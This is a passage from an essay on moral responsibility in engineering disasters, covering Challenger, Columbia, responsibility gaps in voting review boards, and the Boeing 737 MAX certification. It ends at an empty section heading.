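| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What reached the final review of a later flight |
|---|---|---|
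| November 1981 | The first erosion, 0.053 inches deep | Nothing |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | A recommendation to fly and accept some erosion |
| January 1985 | Gas past the first ring in four joints, after the coldest launch yet | One chart, with no mention of temperature |
| April 1985 | A nozzle ring that never sealed, and damage to the second ring | The damage, attributed to the leak test, but not the launch constraint |
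| October 1985 | Gas past the first ring in two field joints | Nothing |

Headquarters did get one fuller account in August 1985, when managers from Thiokol and Marshall presented the whole history of the O-ring damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought this history was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. Aldrich, who by January 1986 ran the program office in Houston, testified that these discussions had bypassed his office.

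### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan first thought the launch was a case of organizational misconduct. As Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster*, she chose three apparent rule violations to study closely and found, thirteen months into the project, that all three had followed NASA's rules. She started again, working through the booster decisions in order from 1977, and concluded that the accident was a mistake rather than misconduct.

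Vaughan found a repeated sequence in the files. Engineers saw damage, treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next flight came back safely, and the decision became a precedent. She calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept as normal the results they first treated as warnings. The erosion limit is an example. When a commission member suggested to Mulloy that the standard for flying had risen as the damage got worse, Mulloy agreed.

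Vaughan attributes the persistence of this pattern to a "culture of production", in which both managers and engineers took for granted that safety had to be traded against cost and schedule. A booster manager told her in 1992 that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings", which cost little.

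Vaughan's explanation for why nobody further up stopped it is structural secrecy, her term for the way divisions, ranks and reporting rules keep information from people without anyone hiding it. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol and Mulloy gave Marshall's reviewers an 18-page analysis, which included a warning that low temperature made leaks more likely. For the final review at headquarters, somebody cut this to a single chart. The chart listed "redundancy" among the reasons for accepting the risk, although NASA had officially stopped claiming redundancy for the joint in 1982. Whoever made the chart had to leave things out, and may well have thought that the temperature was a detail.

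### Mistake or mismanagement?

The Rogers Commission was harsher. *Power to Explore*, the Marshall center's history, summarizes the commission as finding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The commission found that they had accepted growing risk because they "got away with it last time", which Feynman compared to Russian roulette.

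Vaughan has good evidence that the managers were not knowingly gambling with the crew. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the earlier assessments that recommended flying. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, and the commission called only the seven who had objected. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) adds that the managers could have launched that afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. If they had believed the cold was deadly, they could easily have avoided the worst of it.

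Her stronger claim, that the managers "abided by every NASA launch decision rule", is harder to accept. She is right that a waiver at NASA was a signed document that followed an extra review, and that members of the commission talked as if it meant ignoring the problem. But NASA's rules also required Marshall to report a launch constraint to Level II, and the commission found that Levels I and II apparently did not know this one existed. Vaughan also plays down Boisjoly's memo of July 1985. She points out that "catastrophe" was an official category covering over 700 shuttle parts, so the word would not have alarmed anyone at NASA. That may be so, but Boisjoly also went beyond official terms when he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight.

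Both explanations are needed for the silence on the night before the launch. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he had not mentioned Thiokol's objections to Aldrich because they were a "Level III issue", which Thiokol and Marshall had settled and which broke no launch rule. No launch rule covered joint temperature. That much is structural secrecy, but Reinartz, a Marshall manager, confirmed that he had chosen to keep the matter from Aldrich. The commission thought that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves. The warning had no second route either, because nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call, which surprised the commission.

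### Does explaining everyone excuse everyone?

Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed. By her account, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." If the engineers conformed to their culture, the managers conformed to theirs, and the reviewers approved what reached them, nobody seems to be left to blame. Boisjoly had a particular reason to mind, because an account that excuses Mulloy in this way also denies Boisjoly credit for his objections at the time.

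The closest she comes to a reply is in the 1997 article, where she writes that top decision makers are "irrevocably responsible for safety" because their goals and budgets shape what everyone below them does. NASA's leaders had promised Congress more flights than the agency could afford and had declared the shuttle operational when it was still experimental.

This is reasonable, but it does not answer the objection. NASA's leaders were also under pressure, because Congress and the White House had cut their budget. If pressure from above excuses Mulloy, it should partly excuse them too. A better answer is that explaining conduct is different from excusing it. Vaughan shows how easy it was to misjudge the joint. The easier a mistake is to make, the less blame it usually deserves, but how much less has to be judged separately for each person.

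### When ignorance excuses

Taken literally, the epistemic condition is too easy to meet here, because it requires only that a person knew, or should have known, that an act could lead to the outcome. Anyone who had read the criticality list knew that a failed joint could kill the crew, as could the failure of hundreds of other parts. The useful question is whether anyone knew, or should have known, that this joint was much more likely to fail than the people approving the flights thought. A person should have known this if they had a duty to find out and could have done so with reasonable effort from the evidence available at the time.

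Ignorance is innocent when the person had no reason to ask, or asked and reasonably trusted the answer. It is negligent when the person had a reason and the means to find out but did not. It is arranged when the person takes steps to avoid being told.

Negligence is puzzling, because people who don't know they are doing something dangerous aren't choosing to do it. The usual solution is to trace the blame back to an earlier choice. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith imagined a doctor who blinds a premature baby with too much oxygen because he has not read a recent journal article about the danger. He means well when he treats the baby, so if he is to blame, it is for not having read the journal.

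In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), Gideon Rosen asked whether the doctor knew that it was wrong to skip the journal. If not, we have to ask whether he was to blame for that ignorance, and look for a still earlier choice. Rosen argued that we can stop tracing blame back only at a moment when somebody knew that an act was wrong and did it anyway. Since we can rarely be confident of finding such a moment, we can rarely be confident in blaming anyone.

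The O-ring record seems to fit the argument that the normalization of deviance produces bad decisions without anyone knowingly doing wrong at the start. In 1983 Lunney thought that the second ring would usually work, and so did the people who approved the erosion limit of 1984. Mulloy had an explanation for the burned nozzle ring, which he trusted partly because of that limit, so he let flights continue after June 1985. Each decision looked reasonable to the people making it because of the one before.

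In one case, someone did knowingly depart from the rules. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a memo giving 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, though he knew that problems were normally closed only after they were fixed and that this one had not been. Asked why, he told the Rogers Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he rejected the closure, but staff at Marshall recorded it anyway, and the launch constraint did not come up in Challenger's reviews.

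One commissioner suspected that somebody didn't want to be bothered with the problem before every flight. If so, that would be arranged ignorance, but the evidence for it is thin. Russell understood that the request came from James Kingsbury, Marshall's director of science and engineering, who had written to Mulloy in September that the seals needed priority attention.

Russell's memo is a good reason to doubt Rosen's conclusion. If blame requires a knowing wrong, Russell is among the most blameworthy people and Mulloy may be innocent. That seems backwards, because Russell expected the repair work to continue and did not know there was a formal launch constraint. Mulloy had already waived that constraint six times, so another review would probably have changed nothing. Replying to this kind of scepticism in 2008, William FitzPatrick argued that people are blameworthy if they could reasonably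 have been expected to do better, given their abilities and opportunities, and failed through faults such as carelessness or complacency. On this view, the tracing can stop at a careless choice, even if the person did not recognize it as careless.

### An engineer, a manager and an official

Boisjoly accepted the joint as safe enough until 1985, when the nozzle ring failed. He then changed his mind and told his vice president so in writing. He did not have the comparison of damage with temperature that the commission later made. Vaughan quotes him as saying that there was "no scramble to get temperature data" after the January 1985 flight, because nobody expected such a cold spell again. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues maintain that the engineers did ask for the data they needed to explain that flight. His ignorance was innocent if they asked and got nothing, and slightly negligent if they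 did not press for the data, though even then he did more than most to correct it.

Mulloy had nearly all the facts. Sally Ride clearly explained to him that the damage to the nozzle ring had gone far past the calculated maximum, so the calculation for the field joints was suspect too. He answered that the nozzle ring had been faulty from the start, that a weaker leak test had failed to reveal this, and that the field joints already had the stronger test. Tests supported part of this argument. But in March 1984 George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, had written to him that this joint was more likely to fail than the similar one on the Titan rocket, and had proposed a panel to study the putty. Mulloy also kept relying on a second ring, although under the official rating he was not supposed to. He was negligent because he misjudged what the facts meant when he had good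 reasons to check.

He also bears responsibility for the launch constraint that never reached Level II. Aldrich was largely blameless for not knowing about it. Marshall did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so he received no anomaly reports about it, and Marshall dealt directly with headquarters even on the budget for new test casings. Anyone who fails to tell a colleague what the rules require is responsible for some of what the colleague would have prevented.

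Weeks, at headquarters, is a different case from Aldrich. He had signed the 1983 waiver. In April 1984 he signed an order for a formal review of the joints, and in June 1985 he received a memo with a reminder that Thiokol had still not responded to it and a report of the burned nozzle ring. His ignorance looks negligent, and the missing answer is better evidence of this than anything in the engineering charts. He could say that the experts kept telling him the shuttle was safe to fly, and someone in his position has to rely on experts for a great deal, but he needed no knowledge of rubber to notice that an answer about a part that could kill the crew was a year late.

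### Columbia

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas, killing its crew of seven. A large piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and broken the heat protection on the left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth.

The Columbia accident closely paralleled Challenger. The foam was not supposed to hit the shuttle, but debris had struck it on every mission, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance matter. "We were comfortable with it," the program manager said after the accident. While Columbia was in orbit, managers refused engineers' request for satellite images of the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that the organization had tolerated foam problems "without sufficient engineering justification". Board member Steven Wallace said that "it didn't get fixed last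 time" in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*.

Columbia is a less independent test of Vaughan's theory than it appears. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) describes how the board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, read her book two weeks after the accident and urged its ideas on his colleagues. She then joined the staff and wrote the chapter comparing the two disasters. The board's agreement with her is therefore weak evidence for her theory, although the foam strikes and the refused requests for images are facts that do not depend on her interpretation.

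The investigators also compared the foam with other technical problems from the same period and found that NASA had stopped launches to repair some of them. People working under the same budgets, schedules and culture had decided differently. This supports Boisjoly's complaint about puppets, and it complicates the theory by making it harder to say that whoever was in charge had no real choice.

Some of the investigators said almost exactly that about Linda Ham, who headed the team managing the flight and had turned down the images. One called her "just the person who happened to be standing there at the time". This is the excuse from alternative cause, made on her behalf, and it has the usual weakness that it would also excuse anyone else in her position. Turning down the images was also a more direct choice about what to know than anything Mulloy did. It would be arranged ignorance only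 if she had wanted not to find out, and nothing in Vaughan's account suggests that. Whether it was negligent depends on how strong the engineers' case for the images was when it reached her.

NASA's managers had less excuse in 2003 than in 1986 for not knowing their own habits. Mulloy could say that nobody had warned him how a program drifts into danger, but by 2003 a presidential commission had described the process in detail and Vaughan had written a 500-page book about it. She told the board that many organizations had contacted her after the book appeared, but that NASA never had.

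People who work at an organization may not know what it was told seventeen years earlier, and a young engineer in 2003 might reasonably never have read either account. The associate administrator who telephoned Vaughan after her testimony did not have that excuse. He had overseen the changes NASA made after Challenger, and finding out whether they had worked was surely part of that job. He spent two hours telling Vaughan that the two accidents had nothing in common, and later admitted that he had been wrong.

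## A review board that votes: can a group be responsible when no member is?

In both shuttle accidents, somebody could have done better with what they knew. Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps have instead looked for cases in which every member of a group is careful and honest but the group still does something wrong, and the best-known case involves a vote.

Suppose a company makes infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein. Before it sells a new model, three engineers, Amir, Beth and Carl, each review the motor, the battery and the alarm. They vote on whether each subsystem is sound, but not on the pump as a whole. The company releases the pump if a majority approves each subsystem, even if the majorities are made up of different engineers.

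| | Motor | Battery | Alarm | Own view of the pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Unsound | Sound | Sound | Unsafe |
| Beth | Sound | Unsound | Sound | Unsafe |
| Carl | Sound | Sound | Unsound | Unsafe |
| Result | Sound, 2 to 1 | Sound, 2 to 1 | Sound, 2 to 1 | Released |

All three board members think the pump is unsafe, but the company releases it. They would have rejected it unanimously if they had voted on the pump as a whole, but the board would then have struggled to tell the designers what to fix, because a majority thinks each part (the motor, the battery and the alarm) is fine. Philosophers call this mismatch between the majority's judgments of the parts and of the whole the discursive dilemma.

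### Pettit's argument

The philosopher Philip Pettit used a vote of this kind to argue that a group can be responsible when none of its members is. In his example, a committee in an employee-owned firm imposes a pay cut to buy a safety device, although each of its three members opposes the cut. Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) still lists this among the prominent cases in the debate. The same argument can also be made about the pump.

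1. A group can be fit to be held responsible. According to *Responsibility Incorporated*, Pettit's 2007 article, organized groups such as businesses and universities face significant choices, can recognize which options are better, and can choose accordingly.
2. The board did something wrong when it released the pump, and it has no excuse, because it had all nine findings.
3. Each member does have an excuse. Amir, Beth and Carl reported honestly, thought the pump unsafe, and could not foresee what their votes would add up to.
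4. So the board is responsible for the release, and no member is.

In *Responsibility Incorporated*, Pettit also worried that if we never held groups responsible, their members could organize the work so that nobody was ever to blame. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* argues that holding corporations morally responsible has no benefits we couldn't get without it. That may be true of sanctions, since a court can make the pump company pay without deciding whether a company is a moral agent. But the argument doesn't settle whether Amir, Beth and Carl have a good excuse, which matters if anyone proposes to punish them.

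The claim that the board did wrong is fairly secure. Suppose each reviewer is right about a subsystem nine times in ten, their errors are independent, and a subsystem is as likely as not to be sound before review. A subsystem approved by 2 votes to 1 then has a 90 percent chance of being sound, because one vote for and one against cancel out, leaving a single favourable vote. The chance that all three subsystems are sound is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. The odds improve if most subsystems that reach the board are sound, but under the rule the board still treats three doubtful results as certain.

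The members' excuse is weaker. They can't say their votes made no difference, because every subsystem passed by one vote. If Amir had rejected the battery as well as the motor, the pump would have stayed in the factory. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, point out that each member of Pettit's committee could have voted "no" on everything. If voting against one's own beliefs is acceptable, all of them are responsible for the result. If it isn't, Pettit is right. He doesn't say which he assumes.

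Tactical voting is usually a bad idea in a safety review, because somebody might spend months repairing a sound battery that Amir lied about. Braham and van Hees are themselves reluctant to recommend tactical voting to experts who judge facts. Amir can instead report honestly on the battery and then tell whoever ships the pump that the motor makes it unsafe. His excuse holds only if he had no chance to do this, for example because the ballots were sealed and nobody told him the result.

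The members may also be responsible for their honest mistakes. Braham and van Hees mention an objection by the philosopher Frank Hindriks, who holds that people can be responsible for mistaken beliefs. If the battery later fails in a hospital, Amir and Carl are to blame for passing it if the test results should have worried them. There is a gap in blame only if both had good reason to think the battery was sound.

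Another objection is that the members accepted the voting rule. Braham and van Hees note that a committee member who voted against a decision may still be responsible for it if we also consider her choice to join, because the vote might never have happened without her. By agreeing to serve, Amir, Beth and Carl helped create a board that could ship a pump none of them trusted.

The strength of this objection depends on what they could have known about the rule. If each reviewer independently passes each subsystem nine times in ten, three reviewers will each reject a different one about once in 300 reviews. A new member could easily miss that possibility. The person who wrote the rule and anyone who had sat on the board for years had more reason to work through the possible results. But if the rule is as bad as the 73 percent suggests, somebody probably bears design responsibility for it. Writing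 a careless rule is a different fault from knowingly releasing a dangerous pump.

Pettit's case therefore shows that a responsibility gap is possible, but only under narrow conditions. The reviewers must have judged each subsystem reasonably, had no way to object to the release, and had no reason to distrust the rule. Whoever wrote the rule must also have a good excuse.

### Five signatures when three are enough

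Now suppose the company changes its procedure. Dora and Emil join the board, and each of the five reviewers either signs for the whole pump or refuses. The company releases the pump if at least three sign. All five sign, and it injures a patient.

Without Dora's signature there would still have been four, so by the ordinary "but for" test she did not cause the release. By the same reasoning, neither did any of the other four signers. Thompson's amended test doesn't quite fit either, because it covers acts that are sufficient on their own, and no single signature was.

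The NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test solves this. An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually occurred and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it. Three signatures were required to release the pump, so those of Dora, Amir and Beth were enough, but Amir's and Beth's alone were not. Dora is therefore a cause, even though Carl and Emil also signed. The other four are causes for the same reason.

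Braham and van Hees give an example with a good outcome, in which three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. It would be strange to say that none of them helped. They add that the test should apply to what people did, not to their conditional plans. If Emil had planned to sign only if too few others did, and never had to, his plan would technically pass the test, but he would not have caused the release.

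Dora may accept all this and still say that her signature hardly mattered, meaning that it was unlikely to decide the result. It decides the result only if exactly two of the other four members sign. If each signs independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is 6 × *p*² × (1 − *p*)², where 6 is the number of ways to choose the two who sign. The chance is 0.375 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.049 at *p* = 0.9.

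On a board that signs nearly everything, Dora has about a one in twenty chance of deciding the release. Even that chance of preventing an injury is surely worth an afternoon spent reading the test report. Her chance may also be higher when the pump is dangerous. Colleagues who read carefully might each sign for nine pumps in ten overall but for only half of the dangerous ones, which would raise her chance of deciding to 0.375 for a dangerous pump. It stays near one in twenty only if her colleagues sign for dangerous pumps as readily as for any others.

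### Staying out of it

Braham and van Hees hold a person morally responsible for an outcome if the person acted autonomously, the act was a cause of the outcome by the NESS test, and the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Their main contribution is to make the last condition precise. They compare a person's options by their *avoidance potential*, which in their later work is the probability that choosing an option will keep the person from being a cause of the outcome. Someone who caused the outcome is responsible for it if a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential than the option they chose.

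If Dora refuses to sign, she can't be a cause of the release, so refusing has an avoidance potential of 1. If she signs, she avoids being a cause only when fewer than two of the others sign, because the pump then stays in the factory.

| Chance that each colleague signs | Chance that Dora decides the result | Avoidance potential of signing | Avoidance potential of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 1 |
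| 0.9 | 0.049 | 0.004 | 1 |

As her colleagues become more willing to sign, Dora has less influence over the result, but it becomes more certain that signing makes her part of it. This is a good answer to the excuse from alternative cause. Braham and van Hees make the same point with two snipers who both shoot a man. The first knew the second would shoot anyway. He couldn't have saved the victim by holding his fire, but he could have avoided being one of the killers.

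The computer scientists Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, define "could have done otherwise" more strictly. They count people as responsible only if at some point they could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. None of the five reviewers could, because the other four might all have signed. This definition therefore leaves a responsibility gap, whereas Braham and van Hees's holds all five responsible. Braham and van Hees have the better account of blame. If all five had known that the pump was dangerous, it would be absurd to conclude that nobody was responsible for releasing it. The stricter definition is more useful for finding out who had the power to stop the release.

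Avoidance potential leaves two questions open. The first is which alternatives are reasonable. Braham and van Hees excuse a driver who surrenders his car at gunpoint, even if the thief then uses it in a robbery, but they deliberately offer no theory of where to draw the line. A reviewer who would lose her job for refusing is a borderline case. The second is what people know. In their 2009 analysis, Braham and van Hees assume that everybody knows which outcome follows from each combination of choices, so the analysis can't settle cases like the boiler company's 90-degree alloy, where nobody had both facts.

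A person can also have a perfect avoidance potential and still fail in her job. If Dora refuses to sign because she has found a fault, but doesn't tell the others, she is not a cause of the release by this test. But she has neglected a forward-looking responsibility, because the company put her on the board to keep unsafe pumps from patients.

### Gaps or fragments

Even when everyone bears some responsibility, people may be responsible for different things. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), call this fragmentation. In their example, an economics department is filling a job, and the candidates are Ben and Alice, who work on voting theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The committee's vote is tied three ways, and the chairman breaks the tie for Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a voting theorist, since she could have voted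 for Charlie, but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not of a voting theorist. Only the chairman is responsible for both.

Braham and van Hees prove that, where there are at least three possible outcomes, a procedure can't have all of these properties:

- no single person can force every possible outcome;
- every feature of every outcome has somebody responsible for it;
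- everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for the same features.

If a company wants group decisions with no dictator and no gaps in responsibility, it has to accept some fragmentation, meaning that members will sometimes be responsible for different features of the result. The theorem establishes that some combination of choices will produce a gap or fragmentation, but not how often this happens or whether the features involved are important.

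Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than gaps or a dictator, but they see drawbacks to it. When people are responsible for different features, somebody has to judge which features matter more, and anyone hoping to avoid blame can dispute that judgment. It can also seem unfair that people with equal votes end up with unequal responsibility.

The original pump board shows why fragmentation is often reasonable. Amir and Carl voted for the battery, Beth and Carl for the motor, and Amir and Beth for the alarm. If the battery injures a patient, it seems right to question Amir and Carl before Beth. Treating all three alike would make Beth answer for a part she voted against, the same problem that collective responsibility had in the boiler company.

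Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, worked out which voting procedures leave gaps if people may vote against their beliefs. A procedure like the pump board's, where finding a part sound can only help the case for release, leaves none. Gaps can occur when the effect of one answer depends on another. In their example, three experts advise a government on a farm policy. The policy goes ahead only if it creates no inequality and produces a food surplus exactly when one is needed. All three experts answer that it will create no inequality but will produce a surplus that isn't needed, so the government drops it. None of them is responsible under the paper's definition, because no other set of answers would have been a consistently safer way to avoid that result.

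This gap is odd, because the three experts agreed and the government did what their answers implied. Most people would say that the experts were responsible for the advice and, if it was sound, not to blame for it. The example shows a weakness in any definition based only on whether a person could have voted more safely, regardless of whether they supported the result.

### Choosing alone and in groups of eight

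All this assumes that people's care does not depend on the procedure. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, the economists Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested whether people behave worse when they are less likely to decide the result. They had 252 participants, mainly university students in Bonn, choose between receiving €10 and having a healthy young mouse gassed, or receiving nothing and letting it live. The participants had watched a video of the killing. They learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died anyway.

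Of the 124 students who decided alone, 46.0 percent chose the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, at the same time and without learning what the others chose. If any member took the €10, all eight of the group's mice died. In these groups, 58.6 percent of the students took the money, including at least one in every group, so all the mice died.

Falk and colleagues found a similar difference when 241 other students could keep €10 or give it up for a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept the money. In groups of eight, where one member keeping the money cancelled the whole €120 donation, 58.3 percent kept it. When the students unexpectedly had to choose again, the share rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups and by less than one point among those deciding alone.

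The comparison between deciding alone and deciding in a group is good evidence that the procedure changes behaviour. The evidence about why is a little weaker. Students who thought they were unlikely to decide the result were much more likely to take the money, but some might have reported that belief to justify themselves. To check, Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved people to predict the charity results. The average prediction was close to that of the students who had made the choice. If anything, the students greatly overestimated their influence.

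Whether they acted morally worse is debatable. Someone who was sure that another member would take the money could argue that refusing it would cost €10 and save no mice. This is again the excuse from alternative cause. By the avoidance test, everyone who took the money is responsible, because each could have stayed out of the killing. About 18 percent of the students who were certain they would not decide the mice's fate refused the money anyway.

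Unlike the members of these groups, engineers on a review board sign their names, can talk to each other, and have a professional duty to be careful. The experimental rule was also extreme, since any one of eight people could cause the harm. That is closer to a company where any one reviewer can release a pump than to one where several have to agree.

### What this means for sign-offs

The number of signatures a company requires affects how much each one matters. If the pump company required all five signatures instead of three, Dora could no longer tell herself that the pump would ship without hers. She would decide the result whenever the other four signed. If each colleague signs nine times in ten, that would happen about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴), whereas she decides the result only 5 percent of the time under the three-signature rule.

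Requiring a unanimous vote also changes who is responsible under the strict definition. Any one reviewer could have stopped the release, so all five are responsible for it. If the pump is held back, nobody is responsible, because no reviewer could have guaranteed its release. Naumov and Tao find the same pattern in the two-person rule for American nuclear missiles, under which the president has to authorize a launch and two officers have to turn their keys together. All three are responsible if a missile is launched, but none is responsible if it isn't. For dangerous products, it is usually better to have nobody responsible for withholding them than nobody responsible for releasing them, though patients can also suffer when a useful pump arrives late.

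Requiring every reviewer's signature can block sound pumps. If each reviewer independently rejects one sound pump in twenty, a board of five will hold back about 23 percent of them. The requirement also doesn't make reviewers read what they sign. Dora's signature may decide the result, yet she may still sign on trust because four colleagues have checked the pump, much as Marshall and Thiokol relied on each other before Challenger.

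A company could instead let one person make the final decision to release the pump or hold it. Naumov and Tao prove that, on their definition, a procedure in which people can see the earlier choices has no gaps only if every possible course of events gives somebody this power at some point. They call such a procedure an elected dictatorship. Their companion paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), shows that when people decide one after another, an elected dictatorship is also the only way to guarantee that two people never share responsibility for a result. Handing the decision on doesn't remove the responsibility. In one of their examples, a dean who could settle an unpopular question sends it to a committee and remains responsible for whatever the committee decides.

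A sensible arrangement for the pump would give the motor, the battery and the alarm each a named reviewer who could block the release. If the battery failed, everyone would then know whom to ask about it first. But an alarm that drains the battery might pass both reviews, so somebody also has to judge the pump as a whole. The original board never asked its members for this overall judgment, though even Thiokol's managers were asked for one when they were polled. Whoever makes the final decision should see every rejection and the reasons for it, because a tally of 2 to 1 would have hidden that all three reviewers thought the pump was unsafe.

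## The Boeing 737 MAX: divided knowledge and one employee on trial

The pump board had all nine of its findings in front of it, but knowledge about a dangerous piece of flight software on the 737 MAX was divided among separate groups of engineers, test pilots and managers at Boeing and different offices of the regulator. Nobody seems to have put it all together before two airliners crashed. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both planes were nearly new, and in both the software forced the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

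The fullest account of how this happened is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it from about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. It is harsh on Boeing but quotes the company's emails at length.

### What the software did

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In one steep test manoeuvre, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, which the regulations do not allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS),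 software that tilted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

At first, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test pilots found that the plane also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and roughly quadrupled the limit, to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after the pilot had corrected it.

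The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Boeing had not rated an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to require a second. It assumed that pilots would treat it as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they train for, and respond within four seconds. But a failed sensor also sets off a stall warning and false speed and altitude readings. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had never evaluated how pilots would respond to all of these at once.

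Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the US Air Force's refuelling tanker. That version used two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the column.

### Who knew what

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would be too slow. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that anyone reported it to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

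In December 2015 an engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly undone a test pilot's adjustments, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor reading was wrong. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down. A third person thought the problem was not a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the plane badly out of trim. Participants in a meeting on 22 June decided that a faulty reading did not require a redesign. Boeing later said its experts had expected crews to manage with familiar techniques.

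Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, led the MAX programme and had approved the stronger MCAS on 30 March 2016. Teal told the committee's staff that he did not then know it relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had produced the ten-second result. No engineers reported to him directly, and he said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

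About three hours after that approval, Mark Forkner, then Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

Other people at the FAA did know that MCAS now worked at low speed. Boeing says it told the agency so several times, and FAA staff watched the system on test flights. But Boeing never updated some of the safety documents, and an international review found that the information had reached "disconnected groups" within the FAA.

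Much of this is what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, but some of it was deliberate. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older system, Speed Trim. Boeing has replied that its staff often mentioned MCAS to regulators and described it as new. That may show Boeing did not hide the software, but its employees had still planned to play it down.

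Unlike the clerk in the 90-degree boiler story, Boeing's engineers knew what to ask, and some of them got wrong or careless answers, so it is hard to see a responsibility gap here. Teal's ignorance is also difficult to excuse. He could not have known every detail of an airliner, but when he approved letting the software move the tail four times as far, he could have asked what would happen if it activated by mistake.

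### Inspectors on the company's payroll

For more than 50 years, the FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work. It used to appoint individual engineers, who had a contact at the agency. Under a system it set up in 2005, Boeing appoints its own "authorized representatives", and Boeing managers handle most of their communication with the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives, while the FAA office overseeing the company had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers.

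In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA originally kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated one approval to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. The agency had just rejected the second analysis because it needed corrections. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017.

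At least four authorized representatives wrote, approved or received the documents with the ten-second result. No rule required them to tell the FAA. That may protect them legally, but it is a weak moral defence, because anyone who agrees to act for a regulator should expect the regulator to want to know about a result marked "catastrophic". Whoever left the duty to report such results out of the rules also bears some design responsibility.

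The representatives also had reason to fear their employer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Elsewhere the House committee makes the stronger claim that 39 percent had "experienced" pressure. Teal and Leverkuhn knew of the survey but did not consider pressure a significant problem. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that engineers once expected to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

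The FAA had a similar problem. In its own survey, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, though only a quarter of the safety staff who received the survey replied. Michael Collins, a retired FAA engineer, testified that managers had approved the MAX's rudder cables against the advice of the agency's specialists. The committee counted at least 18 officials who had objected. This evidence makes it easier to understand why an engineer might keep quiet about MCAS, but it doesn't show that anyone pressed an engineer to do so.

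### Between the two crashes

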